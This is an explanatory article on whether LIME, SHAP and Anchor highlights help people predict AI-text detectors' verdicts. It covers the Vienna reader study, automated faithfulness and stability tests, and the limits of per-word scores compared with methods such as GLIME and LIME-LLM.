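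All the ChatGPT answers date from the chatbot's first weeks, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times since. Even small changes can affect detectors. Schoenegger cites an experiment by Tu and colleagues in which a detector's score fell from 0.992 on ChatGPT responses from before 18 January 2023 to 0.962 on responses from after 5 March. The age of the answers does not invalidate the comparison between rounds, since everyone was predicting verdicts on the same texts. But the accuracies are a poor guide to how well readers would predict a detector's verdicts on answers from current models, because those verdicts might be harder or easier to predict.

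The choice of texts favoured LIME. The paired answers had more similar explanations than random answers would, and a third of the pairs were chosen because their LIME explanations matched especially well. A reviewer in a school or newsroom would not have answers matched in this way. The students' technical background was also more likely to help than to hurt.

### Predicting the detector is a different skill

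The Vienna experiment did not measure whether people became better at recognising ChatGPT's writing, or at noticing false statements in it.

Predicting a detector's verdicts can differ greatly from judging who wrote an answer. A participant who correctly predicted all of DetectGPT's verdicts on the full set of 305 answers would have called 75 ChatGPT answers human. Yet DetectGPT was the easiest detector to predict. Before seeing explanations, the three groups assigned to it predicted its verdicts correctly 79% to 82% of the time, compared with 71% to 78% for Guo and colleagues' far more accurate detector.

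Predicting the more accurate detector comes closest to identifying the true author, because that detector misjudged only three of the 305 answers. Participants who saw LIME for this detector went from 54 to 49 correct predictions out of 72, which gives no sign that the highlights would have helped them identify authors. This is weak evidence, though, because only four participants were in this group, and people may read differently when they try to imitate a detector than when they try to identify an author.

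Schoenegger and colleagues advise against building the current combinations of detector and explanation method into systems for untrained users. The advice holds even if the fall with LIME was partly chance, because none of the three methods produced a clear improvement. They do think explanations can help researchers who inspect models and datasets, and recommend SHAP for that purpose. Schoenegger notes that these researchers know how the model works and can look at as many explanations as they like, whereas the students in the test saw 18 and spent little time on them.

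### Words that predict well but puzzle readers

Research on fake reviews suggests why highlighted words might mislead people. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) uses the term "unintuitive features" for words that help a model, even on new texts, but conflict with common sense. For instance, "problems" can signal a happy customer because people write "no problems". Such words reflect a real pattern, unlike "Posting" and "Host", which the classifier had picked up from an accident of its training data. But readers can't tell from the word alone what the pattern is.

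Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, worked with 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 that crowd workers had invented. A simple classifier learned to treat "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, probably because people who invent a review tend to write out the hotel's full name, including the city. City names were also among the strongest signs of fakes in reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. Knowing that fakes tend to include the hotel's full name could help a reader judge those reviews, but memorising the word "Chicago" would not.

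The researchers had language models suggest such reasons for 30 predictive words and checked whether the reasons helped to classify reviews. They also report an experiment with 220 people, which Qu, Arguello and Wang published separately in 2025. Participants who received the suggested reasons were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without a classifier's help than those who saw only the predictive words. The experiment compared two kinds of help, so it does not show that the words alone did harm.

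In a follow-up, eight people looked at four genuine and four fake reviews, first with highlighted words alone and then with a reason for each word. The highlights alone confused all eight. They tried to work out why the classifier had picked those words, but their explanations were often speculative and differed from person to person. When they found no reason, they either ignored the highlights or made up an explanation unrelated to how the classifier worked. Once they saw the reasons, they started to think about patterns in the writing, and most accepted some of the reasons and rejected others.

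Something similar may have happened in Vienna. A student who sees "including" highlighted might decide that the detector flags lists, feel that they understand the verdict, and then apply the wrong rule to the next set of answers. This guess would explain both the good ratings and the worse predictions, but not why SHAP, which also shows words without reasons, did not have the same effect. The results of the follow-up on hotel reviews may not apply fully to ChatGPT's answers, because the highlights came from the classifier's own weights rather than LIME and people had written all the reviews.

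Longer highlights don't necessarily solve the problem, even though a whole sentence gives far more context than a single word. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, asked 30 people to judge whether a classifier had assigned medical articles to the right topic. Each person judged 12 articles with only the title and abstract, and another 12 with the most influential sentences highlighted and the classifier's confidence shown. Half of the classifier's assignments were wrong. The additions improved people's opinion of the system but did not make their judgements more accurate.

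Other results are more favourable. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably improved people's decisions about deceptive texts but added little when people judged the sentiment of reviews. The Vienna result therefore may not hold for every task in which people judge where a text came from.

In experiments of that kind, people usually see the classifier's prediction and the highlights for the text they are judging. The highlights can then convey the prediction, which helps whenever the classifier is better at the task than the person. In their review of earlier work, Qu and colleagues note that people helped by a more accurate classifier did better than they would have alone, but worse than the classifier. They would have scored higher by accepting every prediction without reading the explanation.

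A direct test of LIME for reviewers would have to separate the influence of the highlights from that of the detector's verdict. One group would judge who wrote a set of short answers with the detector's verdicts alone, and another would see the same verdicts with LIME's highlights. The researchers would score both groups against the true authors and count separately the answers the detector got wrong, because that is when a reviewer needs a reason to overrule it.

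## Do the highlights match what the detector responds to?

Readers in Vienna may have done worse after seeing LIME because they misread accurate highlights, or because the highlights were inaccurate. To help assess the second possibility, Schoenegger and colleagues also ran five automated tests, two of faithfulness and three of stability. The tests used the same detectors and answers as the reader experiment, and a baseline that gives words random scores shows what results to expect by chance. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

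| Test | Random | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed documents: top word comes from the expected source | 0.565 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.692 |
| Ten words masked: correct verdicts lost | 51.2% | 46.9% | 28.3% | 50.4% |
| Ten words masked: wrong verdicts corrected | 75.1% | 57.3% | 100.0% | 62.3% |
| Agreement between reruns | −0.167 | 0.136 | 0.160 | 0.695 |
| Agreement after a small edit | −0.139 | 0.394 | 0.210 | 0.596 |
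| New endings that flip the verdict (two checks) | 0.486, 0.498 | 0.598, 0.587 | 0.512, 0.289 | 0.799, 0.774 |

### Documents mixed from two sources

Poerner and colleagues devised the pointing game in 2018 as a test for other kinds of classifier. The Vienna researchers cut all the answers into sentences, shuffled them, and joined them into new documents with about as many sentences as an average answer. Most of these documents mix human and ChatGPT sentences. The detector classifies each document, and the explanation method scores the words. When the detector labels a document "machine", the method gets a hit if its top-scoring word comes from a ChatGPT sentence and a miss if it comes from a human one. Anchor doesn't rank the words in its rule, so it gets partial credit based on the share of them that come from the expected source.

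Random scores get 0.565 rather than 0.5, probably because documents with more machine-written words are more likely to be called "machine". LIME's 0.546 is slightly lower, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.143). The average hides large differences between detectors:

| Detector | Random | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 0.635 | 0.605 | 0.681 | 0.812 |
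| Solaiman and colleagues | 0.484 | 0.402 | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| DetectGPT | 0.577 | 0.631 | 0.596 | 0.635 |

LIME did about as well as SHAP with DetectGPT. With Solaiman and colleagues' detector, LIME's top word came from the wrong source 60% of the time, significantly worse than random (p = 0.004). Yet readers gave LIME its best ratings for this detector.

The test assumes that a detector relies on text from the class it predicts. Schoenegger and colleagues consider this reasonable for detectors that are much better than chance, but it can be false for individual documents. A detector might label a document "human" because its shuffled sentences don't follow from one another. A faithful explanation would then highlight the places where the sentences clash, and the test would count those in ChatGPT's sentences as misses. This may have happened more with Solaiman and colleagues' detector, since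 random words scored just under half there, which suggests that its verdicts were barely related to the mix of sources.

The presumption can't be badly wrong, though, because SHAP's scores of 0.812 with one detector and 0.631 with another would be hard to explain if the verdicts had nothing to do with where the sentences came from. LIME was tested on the same documents, so the objection explains its low score better than it explains the gap between the two methods.

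Part of that gap may come from how the methods alter a text. The version of SHAP in the study scores words in groups, so it can test the effect of removing a whole stretch of text, while LIME masks scattered single words. This gives SHAP an advantage on documents built from whole sentences, but it may have the same advantage on real answers if the detector responds more to phrases and sentences than to single words.

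### Masking the highlighted words

The token removal test is more direct. The researchers masked the words in an answer one by one, in descending order of score, and checked the detector's verdict as they went. If the highlights are faithful, masking them should reverse the verdict, whether it was correct or wrong, sooner than masking random words. The three detectors had made 810 correct and 105 wrong verdicts on the 305 answers, and the researchers analysed the two groups separately.

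The paper's table labels these results only with a delta, so 46.9% could be the accuracy lost or the accuracy left. Schoenegger's thesis describes it as the drop in accuracy after ten words. That fits the rest of the description, in which accuracy fell most slowly with Anchor, the method with the smallest number in the column. Masking LIME's ten words therefore removed 46.9% of the detectors' correct verdicts, while masking ten random words removed 51.2%. SHAP's 50.4% is also no better than random, although the thesis's abstract says SHAP beat the random baseline in both faithfulness tests.

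LIME had an advantage over SHAP when fewer than ten words were masked, because accuracy fell slightly faster. A reviewer who looked only at the few strongest colours might therefore see words that matter at least as much as SHAP's top words.

Oddly, masking ten random words in an answer of 50 to 150 words overturned half the correct verdicts. The masks themselves may have made nearly every text look machine-written. If the detectors had called every masked text "machine", they would have lost 55% of their correct verdicts, because humans wrote 442 of those 810 answers. They would also have corrected 84% of their wrong verdicts, because ChatGPT wrote 88 of those 105 answers. The random baseline's figures, 51% and 75%, are fairly close to these.

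This is a guess, since the paper doesn't report which verdicts the masked texts received. Replacing words with random ones had the opposite effect, making texts look more human, but a repeated mask token disturbs a text differently. If the guess is right, the choice of masked words hardly mattered, and the test is weak evidence about either method.

Anchor's perfect score on wrong verdicts is also hard to interpret because there were only 105 such verdicts, and 78 of them came from DetectGPT. Schoenegger and colleagues add that Anchor looks for a set of words that is enough to secure the verdict, not for the most influential words, so its small effect on correct verdicts is less of a failure than it looks.

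LIME did very well on the same kind of test in *Explainable Multi-Loss Distillation Framework for Efficient and Interpretable Shrimp Disease Text Classification* (2026). Removing its keywords reduced accuracy far more than removing random words, and the gap grew with the number of words removed. A text about a shrimp disease presumably contains a few words that determine the classification, such as the names of symptoms. A ChatGPT answer may have no such words, in which case removing any chosen ten could not have much more effect than removing ten at random.

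### Pressing the button twice

The simplest stability test asks for an explanation of the same answer five times. Schoenegger and colleagues measured how well the five sets of word scores agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how much the scores for the same word differ between runs. Expected disagreement is how much scores differ when they are paired without regard to the word or the run. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative if the runs disagree more than expected by chance.

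Suppose one run gives the words A, B and C scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0, and a second run gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. With squared differences as the measure of disagreement, alpha is 0.85. If the second run's scores for A and B are swapped, alpha falls to −0.03.

LIME's alpha averaged 0.136. It was 0.204 with Solaiman and colleagues' detector, 0.179 with Guo and colleagues' and 0.023 with DetectGPT. Anchor's average was similar, at 0.160. Schoenegger and colleagues describe both averages as far below any level that could be considered reliable.

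A reviewer who runs LIME twice on the same answer is therefore likely to see noticeably different highlights. If a teacher noted the highlighted words in a suspicious answer and then ran LIME again in front of the student, either of the two RoBERTa detectors would give the same verdict with the same probability. But some of the highlighted words would probably change, and others would be highlighted more or less strongly. The teacher would have no reason to trust one set of highlights over the other, and the student could fairly ask which set the accusation was based on.

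Alpha can't be converted into a number of words that stay the same, but *S-LIME* (2021) gives an idea of the scale. It ran LIME 100 times on one input, with 1,000 altered copies per run, and kept the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and even those changed rank.

Fixing the random seed would make LIME return the same highlights every time, but another seed would still give different ones. Running LIME several times and keeping only the words that recur would be more informative. With the RoBERTa detectors, five runs at the study's settings would take about two and a half minutes per answer.

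SHAP's alpha was exactly 1 with both RoBERTa detectors and 0.084 with DetectGPT, so its average of 0.695 doesn't describe its behaviour with any of them. The version in the study chooses its altered copies of the text by a fixed procedure, so it always gives the same result if the detector does. DetectGPT makes random changes to the text each time it runs, and SHAP doesn't correct for this. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) similarly reports that SHAP had perfect stability on two datasets because its scores were almost deterministic.

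This consistency is useful in practice because a teacher and a student who run SHAP separately will at least be discussing the same words, but it doesn't make the scores faithful. SHAP also came first in the pointing game, where determinism gives it no obvious advantage.

### One small edit

The researchers tested whether similar answers with the same verdict get similar explanations. They made five versions of each answer, each time replacing one random token (a word or part of a word) with text from the language model T5. They kept only the versions with an unchanged verdict and measured how well the explanations agreed on the words shared with the original.

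LIME's alpha was 0.394 here, compared with 0.136 for reruns on the same text, even though editing a text should not make its explanations agree better. Schoenegger gives a likely reason: this test restarted the random number generator from the same state for every explanation. If two texts have the same length and differ in one word, LIME then masks almost the same positions in both, which removes much of its random variation from the comparison. Without the fixed seed, LIME's alpha would probably have been much lower.

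*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes the same pattern in numerical data. Grouping the numbers into ranges changed LIME's scores in all six conditions, but the change was larger than the variation between reruns in only two of them. The paper recommends always reporting the rerun variation with such results. For the Vienna test, that would have meant rerunning LIME on both texts with new random copies and comparing the variation with 0.136.

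SHAP's alpha was 0.896 and 0.812 with the RoBERTa detectors but only 0.081 with DetectGPT, the noisiest detector. LIME scored higher there, at 0.265, partly because of its fixed seed. SHAP has the better average, but its advantage over LIME depends on the detector.

The test also counts every change in an explanation as a fault. T5 could replace a token with a long passage, and the researchers checked only that the verdict stayed the same, not the probability. If a detector's probability fell from 0.95 to 0.55 because the new passage changed how it processed the rest of the text, a faithful explanation would have to change too. This problem affects all the methods, so it matters more for their absolute scores than for their ranking.

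### A new ending and the opposite verdict

The researchers created pairs of similar texts with opposite verdicts. They removed tokens from the end of an answer one at a time and had another language model write a new ending, until the detector's verdict changed. They discarded pairs in which more than half of the answer had changed, which left 731 pairs across the three detectors.

Both texts in a pair begin the same way, so the ending must have changed the verdict. One check is whether the words of the new ending score higher, on average, towards the new verdict than the words of the old ending did. The other is whether they score higher than the words of the shared beginning. LIME passed these checks in 59.8% and 58.7% of pairs, SHAP in 79.9% and 77.4%, and random scores in just under half. It is unclear which figure belongs to which check, because the results in the paper's appendix add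 up to those in its main table only if the two labels are swapped. This matters little for LIME and SHAP, whose two results are close, but it makes Anchor's 51.2% and 28.9% hard to interpret.

With Solaiman and colleagues' detector, LIME passed the checks in 79% and 90% of the pairs when a new ending changed the verdict from "human" to "machine". When the verdict changed from "machine" to "human", LIME passed in only 56% and 48%, about the same as random scores would. SHAP passed in at least 88% in both directions. With DetectGPT, even SHAP passed in only about 60%.

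The comparison with the shared beginning can fail a faithful explanation. Suppose the beginning of an answer looks human and the old ending looks strongly machine-written. Replacing that ending with a bland one could flip the verdict to "human". A faithful explanation would then score the beginning higher than the new ending and fail the check. The comparison between the two endings doesn't have this problem, and LIME scored below 0.6 on both checks, so the problem can't explain its poor result.

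A language model wrote all the new endings, yet 500 of the 731 flips went from "machine" to "human". Schoenegger and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the test measures only whether the explanation reflects what changed the verdict, regardless of who wrote the ending. That seems right, although the flips also show how easily some machine-written text passes as human.

### Would more copies have helped LIME?

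The most serious objection to these results is that LIME used too few altered copies, at most a fifth of the default 5,000. A 150-word answer has 150 weights to estimate, so the 500 copies used for DetectGPT are just over three per weight.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much the number of copies affects LIME's explanations of text. They explained the same documents with between 1,000 and 7,000 copies and compared the results with the explanations from 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two collections and 71.5% on film reviews. They found that longer documents need more copies and that adding copies helps less and less. They also found that an earlier study with only 500 copies had considerably overestimated LIME's instability. The same criticism applies to the Vienna results for DetectGPT.

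A rough calculation suggests that using the default 5,000 copies instead of 1,000 would have raised LIME's rerun alpha with the RoBERTa detectors from about 0.19 to about 0.54. Reaching 0.8 would take about 17,000 copies, or more than eight minutes per answer on the study's hardware. The calculation treats alpha as the share of variation that the runs have in common, and assumes that random variation shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of copies. It ignores the ten-word limit, which adds instability because words with similar weights near the cutoff can move in and out of the list between runs. *S-LIME* also points out that nobody can tell in advance how many copies are enough for a given input.

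Giving LIME and SHAP similar running times makes the comparison fair for someone choosing between them under time pressure, but not for someone who wants to know how well LIME can perform at its best.

More copies might not fix everything. Random variation pulls LIME's pointing-game score towards that of random words, but with Solaiman and colleagues' detector, LIME scored below random words (0.402 against 0.484), so noise alone doesn't explain the result. Something must have systematically led LIME towards the wrong sentences, unless the pointing game is misleading for that detector.

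The highlights may not match what the detector responds to because LIME learns from copies of the text with words removed, some of them missing large parts. *LIPEx* (2023), which proposes an alternative to LIME, tested what happens when LIME may use only copies close to the original text. LIME's top words changed rapidly as the limit tightened, which means that they had depended heavily on copies very far from the original. Drawing 5,000 such copies instead of 1,000 would still measure how the detector treats text with large parts missing, only more precisely.

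### Broken text

Both LIME and the token removal test depend on how a detector handles text with missing words, which it may never have seen in training. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) shows that removing words produces inputs unlike those a text classifier normally handles, and that masking important words one after another can resemble a deliberate attack on the model. The verdict may therefore change because an important word is missing or because the text has become strange. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) likewise found that masking or erasing words often made a text abnormal for the model being tested, whereas fluent replacements from an editing model did not.

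The problem is probably worse for detectors than for most classifiers. A film review with words missing is still recognisably positive or negative, but a detector may respond partly to coherence. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that accidentally omitted words might be a useful sign of human writing.

One remedy is to train the classifier on masked text, so that gaps are no longer unusual. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this by masking words in half of each training batch. But a reviewer can't retrain a commercial detector, DetectGPT has no such training stage, and a retrained detector might not respond to the same things as the one that flagged the student.

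The other remedy is to fill the gaps with fluent replacements for the masked words. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write these, using only 20 copies per text. They compared the word scores with words that people had marked as important, on a scale where 0.5 is chance level. The largest improvement was on a task in which a classifier judges whether sentences are grammatical. Their method scored 0.598, 135% better than LIME, which puts LIME at about 0.25. The test used just 50 sentences, and agreement with people's choices measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Still, grammaticality resembles machine-text detection in that both depend on how words fit together, which random masking destroys.

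For detectors, though, filling the gaps with a language model creates a new problem. Every altered copy then contains new machine-written text, and the detector's score may rise for that reason alone. The surrogate would then attribute the replacement's effect to the missing word. The Vienna researchers could accept T5's insertions in their test of small edits because they compared only the words that the texts had in common. LIME cannot do the same, because it calculates a word's score from how the detector's output changes when that word is replaced or removed.

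## What a list of word scores leaves out

More copies would make LIME's scores steadier, and more natural copies might make them more faithful. But LIME would still describe the detector as a sum of one number per word, and some behaviour can't be described that way, even when it involves only two words.

### Both words or either word

Suppose an answer contains "furthermore" and "crucial", and no other word affects its score. One detector returns 0.9 only if both words are present. Another returns 0.9 if at least one is. Otherwise, each returns 0.1.

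| Words present | "Both" detector | "Either" detector |
|---|---|---|
| furthermore, crucial | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| furthermore | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| crucial | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With equally weighted copies, each word gets a score of 0.4 for the "both" detector and for the "either" detector. The average output is 0.5 with the word and 0.1 without it for "both", and 0.9 and 0.5 for "either". The surrogate also fits the two detectors equally well, with an R² of 0.67. Only its constant differs (−0.1 for "both" and 0.3 for "either"), and the highlights don't show it.

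Yet deleting "furthermore" changes the "both" detector's verdict to "human" and has no effect on the "either" detector. A student can't tell from the highlights whether the answer would have passed without that word.

LIME normally gives closer copies more weight, which helps a little. If the full text has a weight of 1, each copy with one word 0.5 and the empty copy 0.25, the scores become 0.53 for "both" and 0.27 for "either". Someone comparing the two explanations would notice the difference, but a reviewer has only one of them, and it still shows two equal highlights. A score of 0.27 could just as well come from a detector in which each word adds 0.27.

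SHAP has the same problem, because it splits the total rise of 0.8 equally and gives each word 0.4 with either detector. Anchor would give a different rule for each detector. The first rule would require both words, and the second would require only one, without showing that the other word works just as well. But the readers in Vienna gained almost nothing from Anchor's rules.

### The right words without the rule

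LIME does pick out the right words in both cases. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that this also holds for longer texts, at least when a classifier only checks whether certain words are present. If the classifier requires several words to all be present, those words get large positive scores and the others get scores near zero. One of their test classifiers returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Over 100 runs, LIME's scores matched the theory, and "food" scored higher than the other two words. A reader would see which three words matter, but not that "food" is enough alone while the other two count only when both are present.

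Their formulas also show that the two-word example extends to longer texts. For a long answer and LIME's default kernel, each of the two words scores about 0.51 with the "both" detector and 0.29 with the "either" detector.

LIME represents longer combinations of words less accurately. Suppose a detector returned 0.9 only if all ten words of a stock phrase were present, and 0.1 otherwise. Deleting any one word would lower the score by 0.8, but by the same calculation LIME would give each word only about 0.07. The reviewer might see ten faint highlights, or highlights on other words that happened to score higher in that run. This matters for ChatGPT's answers because a detector may well respond to whole phrases.

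*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from sentiment analysis, "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the model's classification from positive to negative. Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, so a reader might conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise. SPEX also scores combinations of words. It chooses its masks so that it can recover a few important combinations without trying them all. It was up to 20% better than single-word methods at predicting how models respond to long inputs with random parts masked.

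By the paper's formula, this takes roughly 25,000 runs of the detector for a 100-word answer, five times LIME's default. *ProxySPEX* (2025) cuts the number of runs to about a tenth by using the observation that an important combination usually contains smaller combinations that also matter. Both methods still mask words, so they learn from broken text.

Another option is to score groups of words. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves that when features act jointly, a sum with one term per feature has an unavoidable error, and calculates that the minimum error grows rapidly with the number of features. A sum over the right groups can be exact. The "both" detector needs just one group, the pair, with a score of 0.8. The "either" detector needs 0.8 for each word and −0.8 for the pair, which is exact but hard to read as highlights.

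Someone also has to find the right groups. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose them and check how the model's output changes when groups are removed. Participants found the resulting explanations more useful than those from two automatic methods. This is weak evidence that grouping helps people predict a detector, because LIME also did well on perceived usefulness in Vienna.

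### Transformers average their words

Most current detectors use transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer cannot compute a plain sum of word scores, apart from trivial cases such as a model that looks only at the first word. This is because transformers combine information from different words through a step called attention, which gives the words weights that add up to 1 and so produces a weighted average. In a text that just repeats "perfect", each repetition increases a sum but leaves an average unchanged.

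Researchers trained models on artificial texts whose labels followed a sum of word scores. A simpler kind of neural network learned the sum fairly well, but the transformers gave almost the same output however often "perfect" appeared.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each word's position, but the experiments used ordinary models that have them. A more important limitation for anyone using LIME is that the theorem shows that no transformer equals a sum of word scores on every possible text, while LIME's sum only has to be close for altered copies of one answer. An average can look much like a sum over a small range, so the size of the error matters more than whether the match is exact.

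Leemann and colleagues measured that too. They removed up to ten tokens from a text and used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. Their own method, SLALOM, had up to 70% less error than the next best, while LIME and the other methods that fit a sum did about equally badly. SLALOM gives each word a value, which is its effect when it stands alone, and an importance, which sets its share in the average:

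F = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here F is the model's output on a log-odds scale, v is a word's value and s is its importance. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very little importance, so other words easily outweighed it. LIME gives each word a single score, which cannot show value and importance separately.

But highlights mainly show which words rank highest, and LIME was much better at ranking. In a test that depends only on the ranking, where lower scores are better, LIME scored 0.024 on the language model BERT, close to SLALOM's best result of 0.023 and SHAP's 0.026. On GPT-2 it scored 0.230, much worse than SLALOM's 0.050 and SHAP's 0.042. Two of the three detectors in Vienna are closely related to BERT, which is mildly encouraging for LIME, though these tests used reviews, not machine-text detection. SLALOM wouldn't help with stock phrases either, because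 it also scores words one at a time.

### Asking the detector directly

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods including SHAP, someone who uses an explanation to work out what a model would do if one feature changed may do no better than by guessing. For example, they might want to know whether a higher income would help a loan application.

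These methods are "complete": their scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline. They must also score a feature that acts independently of the others as if it were the only one. The first requirement makes the scores depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. For any score and any behaviour near the input, the proof constructs a model with both, so the score can't reveal that behaviour.

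The theorem does not cover LIME, whose scores don't have to add up in this way. It also assumes features that can take many values, such as income, whereas a word in LIME's copies is either present or absent. Finally, it describes the worst case among all models a flexible type of network could represent, and trained models may not resemble that case.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five tables of data and three image collections, but no text. SHAP performed about as well as guessing on almost all of them. LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables but not on the images, and there was no way to know in advance where it would work.

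Their advice is to decide what you want to know and then run the model to find out. This suits reviewers, because anyone who can run LIME can also delete "furthermore" and see what the detector returns. For an answer with 100 distinct words, deleting each word alone and then each pair takes 5,050 runs, about as many as one LIME explanation at the default setting. This would distinguish the two detectors in the example, because deleting one word flips the first detector's verdict, while the second's flips only when both words are deleted. The copies would also stay close to the original, with at most two distinct words missing. The method would fail if the detector had many independent grounds for its verdict, because deleting one or two words would then leave the verdict unchanged.

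### Near copies and far copies

LIME's altered copies of a text lack about half its words on average, so a word's score also reflects how the detector handles broken text. Masks are not entirely new to BERT and its relatives, which learned language by filling in masked words, but their original training masked only about 15% of a text. DetectGPT doesn't normally take masks as input.

Drawing more copies would make reruns agree better, but it wouldn't determine how much weight to give copies with many words removed. If only the full text and the copies missing one word counted, the "both" detector's two words would each score 0.8 and the "either" detector's two words would each score 0. The "either" detector's display would then have no highlights, even though those two words alone produced its verdict. If all copies counted equally, all four words would score 0.4.

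These results are all valid, but they measure different things. A narrow neighbourhood shows what happens after one deletion, while a wide one shows a word's average effect across many texts with words missing. Setting the kernel width can reasonably be seen as choosing which effect to measure, but the reviewer can't see from the colours which one was chosen.

### Causes inside the detector, and truth

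LIME uses only a detector's inputs and outputs, so two detectors that gave the same score to every altered copy of an answer would get the same explanation, even if they worked differently. One might have learned that ChatGPT overuses "furthermore". The other might measure how predictable the text is, as DetectGPT does, and give a high score because "furthermore" is easy to predict at that point, in which case almost any other predictable word would have had the same effect.

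Reviewers don't always need to know the difference. The detector's behaviour is enough to show which edits would change a verdict, but it is less helpful to a teacher who has to decide whether the detector's reason is a fair ground for suspicion.

Word scores are even less able to show whether an answer is correct, because LIME can't add information that the detector lacks. If a medical answer recommends 5,000 mg of a drug instead of 500 mg, the detector's score may not change, since it was trained on labels for who wrote each text, not whether the text was right.

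### GLIME: drawing closer copies

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) try to fix LIME's sampling in *GLIME*. They worked mostly with images, where LIME hides regions of a picture instead of words, and they attribute its instability to copies that get almost no weight. For an image with 20 regions, a copy with half of them hidden gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ at the default kernel width. The few copies with non-negligible weight can't outweigh the ridge penalty, which pulls every score towards zero.

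GLIME draws copies close to the original more often and then counts all copies equally. In the two-word example, the weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 would become probabilities of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. With enough copies, the scores would still approach 0.53 and 0.27. Tan and colleagues prove that this version, GLIME-Binomial, approaches the same result as LIME but needs far fewer copies. It therefore has the same problem with combinations, and it still removes parts of the input.

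In one test, LIME and GLIME-Binomial each explained 100 photographs ten times. Agreement between two explanations of a photograph was the number of regions that both top-20 lists shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. LIME's agreement reached only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 copies, while GLIME-Binomial's reached 0.952 with 128 copies and 0.998 with 1,024. With a much wider kernel, GLIME-Binomial's agreement was 0.493 with 128 copies and 0.661 with 1,024.

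The near-perfect figures may be less impressive than they look. Under the paper's formula, GLIME-Binomial at the default width hides a given region in only about one in nine million copies. If the experiment followed that formula, practically every copy was identical to the original photograph, and the runs would agree because they used almost the same images.

GLIME-Binomial was also more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews, especially with narrow kernels. But the default kernel for text is wide, so copies with half their words missing still influence the fit. Mardaoui and Garreau add that the ridge penalty has little effect with 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words. So vanishing weights probably weren't the main reason for the poor agreement in Vienna, and GLIME would help reviewers of text less than the image results suggest.

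GLIME-Gauss, another version, adds a small random amount to every feature instead of hiding regions, so there is no need to choose a colour for the hidden parts. That choice matters in ordinary LIME, where agreement on the single most important region across six different fillings stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 copies. Text involves a similar choice between deleting a word and masking it, but this solution doesn't work for text submitted to a commercial detector, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount.

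Ten people also rated the image explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96. For wrong predictions, participants rated how much the explanation helped them find the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33. These ratings measure how plausible and useful the explanations seemed to participants, who did not have to predict anything.

### LIME-LLM: fluent copies

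LIME-LLM uses a language model to replace the masked words but keeps LIME's weighted sum. Mihaila and colleagues ask the model for exactly one new version of the text per mask, with the unmasked words unchanged. In half of the versions, the new words should preserve the classifier's prediction. In the other half, they should push it toward the opposite class, and the prompt forbids synonyms for important words, so that "terrible" becomes "great" rather than "poor".

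Keeping the other words fixed is meant to isolate the effect of the masked ones. LLiMe, an earlier method, lets a language model paraphrase freely, which can change vocabulary, grammar and tone together. The researchers compared these methods with LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's internals. For each of three tasks, they used 50 texts that a BERT classifier had classified correctly. The table shows the chance that a word people had marked as important ranks above one they had not.

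| Method | Film-review sentiment | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on all three tasks, but LIME scores far below 0.5 on two of them, which is strange because noise from broken text should pull a method's score towards 0.5. Reversing LIME's rankings on those two tasks would give 0.664 and 0.745, both better than LIME-LLM. Something systematic must have put the marked words near the bottom of LIME's rankings, perhaps the way the comparison treated positive and negative scores.

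LIME may also have lost to LIME-LLM partly because of a bad setting. The paper reports that LIME ran with its default parameters and gives a kernel width of 0.75, but Mardaoui and Garreau give the default for text as 25. If the experiment used 0.75, a 20-word sentence would have had a weight of about 0.003 with one word missing and practically zero with two missing. GLIME's developers blame weights this small for meaningless scores.

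The comparison with SHAP doesn't depend on this, and LIME-LLM's lead there is smaller. On a second measure, which gives more weight to whether the top-ranked words are ones people marked, SHAP scored higher than LIME-LLM for film reviews (0.455 against 0.425). LIME-LLM's main score for film reviews also varied with the language model used, falling from 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.578 with GPT-4.1.

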